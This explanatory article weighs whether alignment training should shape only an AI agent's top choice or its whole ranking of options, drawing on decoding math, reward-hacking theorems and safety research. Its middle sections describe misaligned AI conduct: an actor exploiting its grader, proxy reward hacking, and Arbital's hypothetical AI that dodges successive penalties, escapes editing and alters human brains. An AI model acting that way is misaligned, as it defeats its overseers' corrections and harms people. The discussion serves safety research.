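# Should alignment training constrain an agent's full ranking of options or only its choice?

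## Options, rankings and choices in a trained agent

In alignment training, engineers adjust a capable model so that it behaves as people want. The result is an agent in the thin sense that it takes one of several options open to it in a situation. An option is a whole response for a chatbot or an action for a game-playing program, and it may be an entire plan for a system that looks several steps ahead. Researchers agree that training should make the agent's preferred option acceptable, but they disagree about lower-ranked options, such as a reply that a chatbot would give once in a thousand attempts or a plan that a planner scores and then discards. How much those options matter depends on how the agent selects which option to carry out.

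### From tokens to whole responses

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, builds a response out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the steps. The model reads the text so far and computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that every result is positive and all of them sum to 1. The system picks one token, appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way:

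P(response) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

The softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training can make a bizarre or harmful string of tokens less likely but not impossible.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn a situation into an action. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) separates deterministic policies, which return one action for each situation, from stochastic policies, which give each action a probability. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a stochastic policy, with the prompt plus the unfinished response as the situation and the next token as the action.

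### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

Decoding is the step that picks a token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely next token at every step. Mathematicians write "argmax" for the highest-scoring option, or for the rule of always taking it. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as its token is probable. A token with probability 0.45 may have the largest piece, but the dart still lands elsewhere 55% of the time.

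Temperature is a number that adjusts the probabilities of tokens before one is sampled. The system divides every score by the temperature T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that sampling turns into greedy decoding as T approaches 0, follows the model's own probabilities at T = 1, and makes all tokens about equally likely when T is far above 1. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) counts temperature sampling among the most common decoding methods.

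No temperature above zero removes an option altogether. To remove options, engineers use truncation, which deletes the least likely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Aboulalaâ's reason for truncating is that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a response of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then continues from the mistake.

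Greedy decoding does not always find the most likely whole response. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and with "Sorry" with probability 0.4. After "Sorry" it nearly always continues in the same way, so that one refusal has a probability of almost 0.4. After "Sure" it has three equally likely continuations, so each of those responses has a probability of 0.2. Greedy decoding starts with "Sure" and produces a response about half as likely as the refusal. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a similar four-token example, in which choosing a second token with probability 0.3, instead of the most likely one, leads to a sequence with a total probability of 0.054, higher than that of the greedy sequence.

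Sampling rarely produces the most likely response. Welleck and colleagues compare this to flipping a coin 100 times when it lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but a typical run is a near-even mix of heads and tails. Any particular long response likewise has a tiny probability, so it usually makes more sense to group responses by kind, such as refusals or harmful replies, and rank the groups rather than individual strings.

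### Three ways to order the same options

Economists and philosophers describe choosing with a choice function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as a function that takes any subset of the possible alternatives and returns the ones the chooser has not ruled out. The subset available on a given occasion is the menu, and the option the agent takes from it is its choice. When the menu changes because a filter blocks the agent's preferred reply or a tool it needs is out of service, the agent has to take an option it would otherwise have passed over. A lower-ranked option is any option below the agent's first choice, but which options count as lower depends on the ordering used.

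A language model always has a probability ranking, which orders options by how likely the model is to produce each one.

The value ranking orders options by a score. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the value of an action as the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A planner that always takes the highest-valued action has a complete value ranking, but the order below the top action does not affect its behavior as long as the available actions stay the same. A reward model, which is trained to score responses as people or other judges would, also produces a value ranking.

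An agent can convert its estimated values for actions into probabilities of choosing them, and the conversion rule determines how much of the value ranking is preserved. One common rule, the Boltzmann policy, applies a softmax to the values. In the overview's example, at a temperature of 1, two actions with estimated rewards of 4 and 6 get probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, while actions at 4.9 and 5.1 get 0.45 and 0.55. Another rule takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all the actions, so it assigns 0.05 and 0.95 in both cases. With more than two actions, it would give every action below the best the same probability, whether mediocre or disastrous.

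The ranking that people would want may match neither of the agent's own rankings. Aboulalaâ notes that high probability means a text is typical, not that it is correct. Welleck and colleagues treat an output's acceptability to the user as a separate quantity, which developers typically do not know how to measure. The model's probability is at best a proxy for it. People also disagree about rankings. Two people who both put a dangerous reply last may still differ over whether a vague answer is better than a flat refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common ways to handle conflicting preferences, including majority rule and adding everything up on a single scale, and finds no simple solution that is plausible in every application.

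### Two agents with the same first choice

Suppose, for example, that a user asks a chatbot for help with something dangerous, and the chatbot can refuse, reply vaguely or give a harmful reply. Suppose also that people would prefer these options in that order, and that the agent picks a whole reply in one step, so greedy decoding takes the most likely one. Agent 2 has the same probabilities as Agent 1, except that those of the vague and harmful replies are swapped.

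| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the refusal | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the vague reply | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| Probability of the harmful reply | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| Greedy decoding gives | refusal | refusal |
| Chance of harm in one sample, temperature 1 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Chance of harm in one sample, temperature 2 | 2.6% | 18% |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply in 1,000 samples, temperature 1 | 63% | almost 100% |
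| Chance of harm if the refusal is unavailable, temperature 1 | 2% | 98% |

Under greedy decoding, both agents refuse this request every time, so no test that looks only at greedy output to it can tell them apart. Sampling can, but it usually takes many draws, because a single draw from either agent is likely to be a refusal. If each independent draw has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Agent 1, this is 63% over 1,000 draws. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to a deployed model in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces one harmful output a day on average.

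The temperature rows show that the deployer also affects the rate of harm. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 multiplies Agent 1's rate by about 26 without changing the model or its ranking. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the rate to about one in a million.

The agents differ most when the refusal is unavailable, for example because the surrounding software rejects refusals and requires another reply. The two remaining options have a combined probability of 0.05. When their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, Agent 1 gives the vague reply 98% of the time and Agent 2 gives the harmful one 98% of the time. With greedy decoding, Agent 1 would always give the vague reply and Agent 2 would always give the harmful one.

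This last calculation assumes that removing one option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. Truncation works that way by construction. A real block may not, because an error message or a repeated demand changes the text that the model reads, and therefore its probabilities. People break a related assumption, often made in decision theory, that removing options a person would not have taken does not change what the person takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who would take an apple if the basket also held an orange, but politely takes nothing when the apple is the last piece of fruit. A ranking inferred from one set of options can therefore be a poor guide to choices from another set.

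The order of the options is also distinct from the probability of each one. An agent with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 ranks the three replies as Agent 1 does, yet gives the harmful reply a quarter of the time. Another agent might refuse in all but two cases in a million but, when it doesn't refuse, give the harmful reply three times as often as the vague one. Its ranking is wrong, but ordinary users would almost never find out. If it could not refuse, it would give the harmful reply 75% of the time.

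### What training could aim at

For an agent that decodes greedily, "its choice" can only mean the option it takes. For an agent that samples, it may mean the top option or the whole distribution the agent draws from. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) adopts the wider meaning, treating decoding as a decision over distributions and greedy decoding as the special case that puts all the probability on one token. On that reading, Agents 1 and 2 make different choices, and constraining "only the choice" already involves addressing Agent 2's 0.049. On the narrower reading, they make the same choice and differ only in the underlying probabilities. Part of the dispute over alignment training comes from this ambiguity and should disappear once both sides say which meaning they intend. They would still disagree substantively about options that hardly show in behavior on the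 present menu, such as the plans a greedy planner scores but never carries out.

Preference training is the usual way to move a model toward the ranking people want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first teach a base model, which only continues text, to answer questions. They then collect judgments about which of several responses to a prompt is better, and train a reward model on those judgments. In the last step, the language model generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the reference model, which is the model before this step. A shorter method, direct preference optimization,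 skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Preference training is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

There are four main positions on what alignment training should constrain. The first is that it should constrain only the agent's choice, so that the agent acts acceptably however it ranks the other options. The second, more demanding position is that it should constrain the whole ranking, so that when the best option is missing the agent chooses the best of those that remain. The third is that it should disregard the ranking and limit the tail probability, which is the total probability of the harmful responses that a model rarely produces. Zhao and colleagues try to do this by training directly against low-scoring responses. The fourth is that it should deliberately leave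 some options unranked, so that the agent has no preference between them.

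## The case for constraining only the choice

The argument for constraining only the agent's choice is that an option the agent never carries out affects nobody. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply a probability of one in a million and then refuses, the user sees only the refusal. If a planner ranks a reckless plan ninth and carries out its top-ranked plan, the reckless plan has no effect. On this view, engineers should spend their effort on what the agent actually says and does.

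Constraining only the choice also requires specifying much less. With ten options, identifying the best one takes about 3.3 bits of information, while identifying the full order takes about 21.8, because there are 3,628,800 possible orders. These figures exaggerate the difference, since a model that learns to avoid one bad reply will usually avoid similar ones too. But constraining only the choice also spares developers most disputes over how to rank the options below the best one.

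Few researchers defend this position whole. The best arguments for its parts come from people who would not all accept the conclusion.

### Setting the selection rule from outside

A ranking affects behavior only through the rule that turns it into a choice, and the deployer often controls that rule. Agent 2 in the earlier example gives a harmful reply in 4.9% of samples, but it always refuses under greedy decoding. A deployer who wants to sample can add a filter. If the filter catches 99% of harmful replies and replaces them with a standard refusal, Agent 2 does harm in 0.049% of samples, about half the rate of the better-ranked Agent 1 without a filter. The same filter would bring Agent 1 down to 0.001%, so a better ranking still helps, but the deployer can also reduce harm without changing the ranking.

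This works only for someone who controls the rule. A company that runs its model on its own servers sets the temperature and the filters, but if it publishes the weights, whoever downloads them controls both. Greedy decoding also has to select an acceptable reply for every prompt, and rephrasing a request may make the harmful reply the top-ranked one. If a filter rejects a reply and has the model generate another, instead of substituting a fixed refusal, the set of options changes and the ranking of the remaining replies matters again.

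### The cost in variety

Training that makes every option except the preferred one less likely can eliminate options that users want. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to invent a monster for a game set underground. Each of the ten samples was a fine answer on its own, but all were nearly identical translucent child-spirits, with names like Hollow Echo and Hollow Glimmer.

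To measure the loss, they compared three base models with their "instruct" versions, the same models after post-training (all training that follows the base model). NoveltyBench measures how many functionally different answers a model gives when it receives the same open-ended prompt repeatedly. HarmBench measures how often a model fulfills harmful requests. The table also gives results for ReDiPO, a method Samuel and colleagues designed to restore the variety.

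| | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers, base model | 8.78 | 8.17 | 8.79 |
| Distinct answers, instruct model | 2.56 | 5.57 | 5.16 |
| Distinct answers, after ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.43 | 7.42 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, base model | 41.3% | 55.4% | 52.5% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, instruct model | 4.2% | 10.4% | 22.5% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, after ReDiPO | 2.9% | 8.3% | 19.2% |

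Post-training removed 71%, 32% and 41% of the three models' distinct answers and made the models much safer. The results in the ReDiPO rows suggest that the gain in safety did not require this loss of variety. ReDiPO samples 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the instruct model, and has the instruct model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style. It discards unsafe and poor answers, then pairs up answers of similar quality. It uses direct preference optimization to train the instruct model to prefer the answer in each pair that is less like the rest. Much of the variety returned, and the rate of harm did not rise. The small falls in that rate are within the margin of error, and each result comes from a single training run.

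These findings support the choice-only view less than they seem to. ReDiPO constrains the ranking, since it trains the lower-ranked options in a way that raises the good ones and leaves the bad ones low. The instruct models lost their variety in ordinary post-training, which Samuel and colleagues describe as largely judging one response at a time, and that is close to what the choice-only view recommends. The case for leaving the alternatives alone is therefore only a case against suppressing them indiscriminately.

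Suppressing variety doesn't reliably make a model safer, either. When Samuel and colleagues gave the LLaMA model a further round of ordinary preference training, its number of distinct answers fell from 5.16 to 3.67, while the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 22.5% to 36.7%. Increasing variety carelessly can also make a model less safe. In a direct comparison on Qwen3-4B, DDPO, an earlier method that gives extra weight to unusual answers, produced more variety than ReDiPO, but the model fulfilled 29.6% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5% under ReDiPO.

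Wanting varied outputs also creates a problem for constraining only the choice. Greedy decoding is the simplest way to make lower-ranked options harmless, but it gives the same answer every time. A deployer who wants ten different monsters has to sample, and therefore has to care about the lower-ranked options too.

### Turner's argument about grading plans

A correct ranking is even harder to get for an agent that plans. An agent with 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible plans, and nobody can check the scores of more than a tiny fraction of them. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a series of 2022 essays that an aligned agent does not need correct scores for all its plans. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

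Turner criticizes a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader, such as a reward model or a simulation of a wise person's judgment, scores them. If the actor aims only for a high score, the grader has to be right about every plan the actor can come up with. The actor would choose a terrible plan over all the good ones if the grader mistakenly scored it highest.

This happens because of the optimizer's curse. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, and the error grows with the number of candidates. Suppose every plan is worth nothing and the errors in the scores follow a standard bell curve. The top-scoring of 10 plans will then score about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, and the top-scoring of a million about 4.9 too high. A clever actor makes this worse, because it can study the grader and look for its mistakes.

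Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, she gives him a desire for plans that she would rate as hard work. As he grows cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and so overrates any plan that keeps him near the teacher. Later he discovers that certain scribbles on a blackboard, combined with a tilt of the head, would raise her rating into the millions. In the other version, she gets him to care about working hard. When his friends start talking about a video game, he foresees that he will daydream in math class, so he walks off and asks one of them about the homework. He considers a few plans and picks one. He has no reason to look for a plan that would fool his own judgment, because being fooled would mean getting less work done.

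Turner concludes that an agent of the second kind can have rough values. On this account, a value is a large collection of small influences on decisions, each active only in some situations. A person who loses one of the thousands of reflexes that make up a taste for candy still likes candy, but a flaw of the same size in a grader could be fatal under a powerful search for plans that exploit it. Turner does not object to scoring plans in itself. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader harmlessly.

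Critics doubted the distinction. Turner had sketched the better agent as a short program that starts with an empty plan, generates five changes to it, adopts the first that raises the predicted number of diamonds (the agent's goal in the example), and repeats until no change helps. One critic observed that this program is itself a search for plans that score well with an internal grader, and asked for a definition that would exclude it. Turner offered several but was satisfied with none. Turner's substantive answer was that the source of the plans matters. An agent whose training rewarded making diamonds will mostly think of plans about diamonds, while one rewarded for raising a score will also think of ways to cheat the scorer.

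That answer is plausible, but it makes the agent's safety depend on certain plans being unlikely to occur to it. Ordering plans by how likely they are to occur to the agent is also a ranking, so Turner's argument relaxes the demand for a correct value ranking by relying on a good probability ranking.

Another criticism was that an agent's values might come out slightly wrong. An agent whose idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's will pursue plans that look to the programmer exactly like exploits, even though no part of the agent has fooled any other part. One critic argued that a fair comparison has to allow for imperfection in both designs, in which case one kind of agent manipulates its grader and the other fights people for resources. Turner agreed that an agent with bad values would be deadly. He and his critics still disagreed about which design is easier to get right, and no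 experiment in the exchange addressed that question.

It is also uncertain how much searching is safe. People consider few plans at a time, yet one critic pointed out that they regularly talk themselves into cults and ruinous ideologies. Turner agreed that this sometimes happens and increased an estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but did not think this mattered much to the original argument, which was about agents that search for the highest score. The critic replied that a capable AI system might have to search as much as a whole society does. Elsewhere Turner accepted a reader's example in which the hard-working boy learns a little neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to cure his distraction. Another worry is that an agent made of rough habits could work out what its habits are for, adopt that as an explicit goal and pursue it as hard as it can, so that small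 errors in the goal would matter again.

Turner's argument is strongest for an agent that considers a few plans from a sensible source. Turner does not extend it to a chatbot's rare replies or conclude that only the top option matters. An agent that compares five plans still needs roughly correct scores for all five.

### When one reward can stand in for another

Turner argues in prose about how far a score can be wrong before it does damage. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove exact results on a closely related problem. Engineers can seldom write down the true reward, which captures what people want, so they train the agent on a proxy. Skalse and colleagues ask when an agent that improves on the proxy could get worse by the true reward.

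Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. Two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

Two rewards are *unhackable* on a set of policies if they never rank two of those policies in opposite orders. Ties do not count as disagreement, so a proxy may give equal value to two policies that the true reward values differently. The condition holds automatically if one reward is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or if the two rewards are *equivalent*, meaning they put all the policies in the same order. The interesting proxies would lie between these two cases, simpler than the true reward but safe to optimize.

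Unhackable proxies exist for some sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, while one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

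That robot follows a fixed plan, but the room for error disappears once policies can be random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it. A set is open if any sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. The policies that give every action some positive probability form an open set, so the theorem covers the set of all random policies.

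For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice among actions A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The actions rank in the same order under both.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A 60% of the time, C 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The mixed policy scores higher than "always B" on the true reward (0.6 to 0.5) but lower on the proxy (0.6 to 0.9). The same reversal occurs for every mixture of A and C that takes A more than 50% but less than 90% of the time. Removing it would require lowering the proxy reward for B to exactly 0.5. Ranking all the mixtures correctly therefore requires the right distances between the actions as well as the right order. In a single choice like this one, only rescaled or shifted copies of the true reward rank every mixture correctly. Skalse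 and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many steps, where a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by its visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted.

The results are more favorable for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues state that for any true reward, and any finite set with at least two policies whose visit counts differ, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mainly about errors in an agent's learned model of its surroundings, makes a small correction to this statement by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line.

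With two policies, for example, the visit counts always lie on one line. Any non-trivial reward ranks one policy above the other, so two such rewards give either the same ranking or opposite rankings. The condition holds for the three policies "always A", "always B" and "always C". A proxy that gives them rewards of 1, 1 and 0 ranks A and B equally, but it never reverses the true order.

Even when corrected, the guarantee is only that some safe and simpler proxy exists. The proxy that engineers have may not be that one, as the attic-only robot shows.

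### What the theorems imply for the choice-only view

The impossibility theorem undercuts one ambitious version of the rival view, which requires a learned reward to rank every randomized policy correctly. Only the true reward can do that, and no reward model trained on human judgments will match it exactly. If safety required such agreement, no agent trained with one of these models would be safe.

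Supporters of the choice-only view might also find support in the example, because both rewards are highest for "always A". If training always found the best policy, only the top of the ranking would matter. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any given behavior, some reward function makes it optimal, so it is always possible in principle to rank the desired policy first. But they do not assume that training finds the best policy. Real training moves through a series of imperfect policies, and where it stops depends on how the proxy compares suboptimal policies.

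The theorem still applies when only good policies are compared. Skalse and colleagues show this for the set of policies whose value is within a fixed margin of the best, and for the set of policies that take one particular action in each state with at least some fixed probability below 1. The theorem covers both sets because each contains an open set, however narrow the margin. In the three-action example, suppose one policy takes A 99% of the time and B 1%, and another takes A 99.7% of the time and C 0.3%. The first has a true reward of 0.995 and a proxy reward of 0.999, while the second has 0.997 for both. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher, even though both policies take the best action almost every time.

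The loss from the mistake is only 0.002 here, and a defender of the choice-only view could fairly call that negligible. But it could be much larger if C were a disaster with a true reward of −1,000 that the proxy still scored at 0. Both rewards would still rank the actions A, B, C. A policy that takes A 98% of the time and B 2% has a true reward of 0.99 and a proxy reward of 0.998. A policy that takes A 99.9% of the time and C 0.1% scores higher on the proxy, at 0.999, but its true reward is slightly below zero. Both policies take the best action most often, but the proxy scores the worse policy higher because it understates how bad C is.

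The results more firmly support a selection rule with no randomness. Greedy decoding turns a model into a deterministic policy, and a finite environment has only finitely many of those, so a coarse proxy can be safe. A very low temperature does not have the same effect, because it leaves every action with some probability. However, greedy decoding at deployment does not change the earlier training, during which a language model normally samples.

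Skalse and colleagues warn against reading too much into the theorems. Their definition counts any reversal, however slight or unlikely to arise in training. It also counts harmless ones. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on its proxy and well on the true reward, but there is no need to worry that it will learn to do so. Two hackable rewards may therefore never lead to hacking in practice. The theorem also does not directly cover real language models. A network with fewer adjustable parameters than combinations of situation and action cannot make every small change to its policy independently, so the policies it can reach do not contain the open set the theorem requires. For infinite sets of that kind, Skalse and colleagues give only examples, one in which a simpler safe proxy exists and one in which the same proxy fails.

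They advise using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. This fits the choice-only view in one respect, because it tests what the agent does rather than how well its reward model grades options. But if an agent samples its actions, what it does includes actions it takes only once in a thousand times.

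## The case for constraining the whole ranking

The argument for constraining the whole ranking starts from the fact that the menu of options available to an agent can change. An engineer who has checked only the agent's first choice from the full menu doesn't know what it will choose when that option is missing. For the agent to act acceptably on every menu it might face, training has to constrain its fallbacks too. If its choices from different menus are consistent with one another, its first choice and fallbacks form a ranking.

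### From consistent choices to a ranking

Economists proved that last step decades ago. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) states the result for an agent that takes exactly one option from every nonempty menu drawn from a finite set. The agent behaves as if it always took the highest available option in a strict ranking if and only if removing options it did not choose never changes its choice. Formally, if c(B) is the option it takes from menu B, then c(A) = c(B) for every smaller menu A that lies inside B and contains c(B).

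One direction is immediate, since the highest-ranked option on a menu stays highest when lower-ranked ones are removed. The other direction takes three steps.

1. Say that x ranks above y if the agent takes x from the menu {x, y}. The agent always takes exactly one option, so this settles every pair.
2. The pairs never form a loop. Suppose x ranks above y and y ranks above z, and consider the menu {x, y, z}. If the agent took y, it would still take y after z disappeared, but it takes x from {x, y}. If it took z, it would still take z after x disappeared, but it takes y from {y, z}. So it takes x. It still does so after y disappears, which means that x ranks above z.
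3. On any larger menu, let x be the option the agent takes. Remove everything except x and one other option y. The agent still takes x, so x ranks above y. The same goes for every other option on the menu, so the agent has taken the highest-ranked one.

With three options, there are 24 ways to choose one option from each of the four menus that contain at least two. The condition excludes all but the six that come from a ranking.

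The statistician Herman Chernoff introduced the condition in 1954. Kenneth Arrow's *Rational Choice Functions and Orderings* (1959) gives the stronger condition needed for agents that may pick several options as equally good. In *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference* (1971), Amartya Sen split that stronger condition into property α, which is Chernoff's condition, and property β. Under property β, an agent that picks two options as equally good on a small menu can't pick only one of them on a larger menu.

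For a consistent agent, a badly placed option does harm on any menu where it is the highest-ranked option available. Supporters of the whole-ranking view conclude that developers can't secure good behavior on all menus if they ignore the order below the top.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A thought experiment in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from the former online encyclopedia Arbital, shows what can happen when developers correct only the top option. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, defined over the states of people's brains. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers add computing power, and the AI begins to think of new options. The programmers can see its plans before it acts, so each time they find a bad one, they add a penalty to its goal.

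| The AI's new plan | What the programmers then penalize |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | The AI giving people drugs on the current prohibited list |
| Research a happiness drug that is not on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate system that administers heroin | Machines of any kind forcing heroin on people |
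| Pay humans to administer heroin | Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will, with room left for the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| Run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

After the last penalty the AI goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. It keeps getting more capable, until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Then it thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce enormous quantities of their own opiates, and then looking after the twitching bodies.

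In Arbital's notation, the AI's goal in round i is a function Uᵢ, and its best attainable plan is Xᵢ. The programmers add a penalty Pᵢ, which produces a new goal Uᵢ₊₁. The penalty lowers the value of Xᵢ and of everything else in the penalized category but leaves all other values unchanged. A plan just outside the category therefore keeps its high value. Stuart Armstrong's post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* argues that the AI attempted the banned behavior because it scored well, so close variants probably score well too.

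This process would end if the AI's options were fixed. If 1,000 harmful plans outrank taking out the garbage, 1,000 single corrections are enough, and three corrections that each remove 90% of the remainder leave only one. But if the AI also becomes more capable between corrections, so that the number of harmful plans it can think of grows tenfold each time, there will still be 1,000 at the next round even though each correction removes 90% of them. The quiet period after the sixth penalty is misleading for the same reason. The AI's goal still ranks drugged happiness above ordinary helpfulness, and the AI has only run out of unpenalized ways to pursue that goal.

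Arbital lists three preconditions. The agent must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that a search blocked from one plan can find a similar one. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a programmer who forbids the center square can check that no other square is strategically almost the same. Finally, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess is rich, but a program with an exact definition of a win doesn't need endless patching. A weak early program might still need some, since if it were forbidden to keep throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board, it might use the left edge instead.

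Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a system built to maximize an explicit goal minus ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed" anyway. He expected reasonable people to work on other designs, so the problem might never come up in this form. The article's author suspected that their real disagreement was about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich set of options. The author thought that even agents designed to do what an overseer approves of would end up maximizing in this way once someone specified the design in detail. A reader of Armstrong's post objected, more practically, that the people who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write fairly general patches and to tell when the model itself needs fixing.

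The thought experiment is a strong argument against repeatedly correcting the top option, but a weaker one for ranking everything below it. Arbital's own remedy is to keep the AI within conservative categories of approved strategies, instead of letting it search everything except a list of banned ones. This restricts the available options, which requires a good account of which plans are acceptable but not of how to rank the rest.

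### Rankings that shift with the menu

The theorem applies only to agents whose choices are consistent across menus, and there is good evidence that language models' choices are not fully consistent. When the prompt lists the options, adding one changes the model's input, which can change the relative odds of it choosing the others.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured this in Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They had Jev label customers' requests and news stories, and compared the odds between the correct label and its strongest wrong rival before and after adding a third option. On the customer requests, adding an unrelated news topic typically shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.2, after allowing for random variation between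 calls, even though the topic itself received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer shifted them by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7, and padding the list to 255 options shifted them by a factor of nearly 3.

A change in the odds between options does not always change the choice. On a set of banking questions, Jev's top option changed in 5 to 6% of cases when most kinds of third option were added, and in 15% when the added option was a paraphrase. These figures may overstate the inconsistency, because Jev's output also varies slightly between identical calls, and because switching to the new option would not violate Chernoff's condition.

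Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, similarly found that the order of models' preferences was much more consistent than the odds of their choices. They had twelve models choose between investments, each described by its expected return and risk, answering with a single token. When a model preferred one investment to a second and the second to a third, it preferred the first to the third 85.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. All twelve models also gave more probability to an investment that was better on both return and risk than to one that was worse on both. To test the odds, Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was worse than both of the others and scored the stability of the odds between the original two from 0 to 1. The models' average scores ranged from 0.920, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor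 of about 1.2, to 0.122, which corresponds to a factor of about 15.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability affects choices only when two options are nearly tied. If the same holds for harmful options, which neither study tested, a developer should want a wide gap between acceptable and harmful replies. A fifteenfold shift can reverse the order of two options if one starts twice as likely as the other, but not if it starts 1,000 times as likely.

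People are inconsistent too. In the attraction effect, people reverse their choice between two options after someone adds a decoy that is clearly worse than one of them but not the other. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) credits this effect to a 1982 paper by Huber and colleagues. According to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), Bösch found in 2025 that decoys also sway language-model agents that shop through a graphical interface.

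An agent can follow an orderly procedure and still have no ranking. Rubinstein and Salant describe a chooser who first discards any option that another one on the menu dominates, then picks the best of what remains. Let a be a safe plan and c a harmful one, and let b dominate c. Suppose the chooser prefers a to b, and c to a. From {a, b, c} it discards c because of b and takes a, so it would pass a safety test on the full menu. If b becomes unavailable, the chooser no longer discards c, so it takes the harmful plan.

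There are two ways to defend the idea of a stable ranking. One is to apply the condition only when a change of menu tells the agent nothing new about the options, which would excuse the polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* expresses doubt that anyone can identify those cases without relying on criteria much like the condition itself. This is especially difficult for a language model, because every change in the listed options is new text. The other way is to assume that an agent who chooses inconsistently has a real ranking but does not fully perceive it. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, proves that relaxing the condition in a certain way is equivalent to making this assumption.

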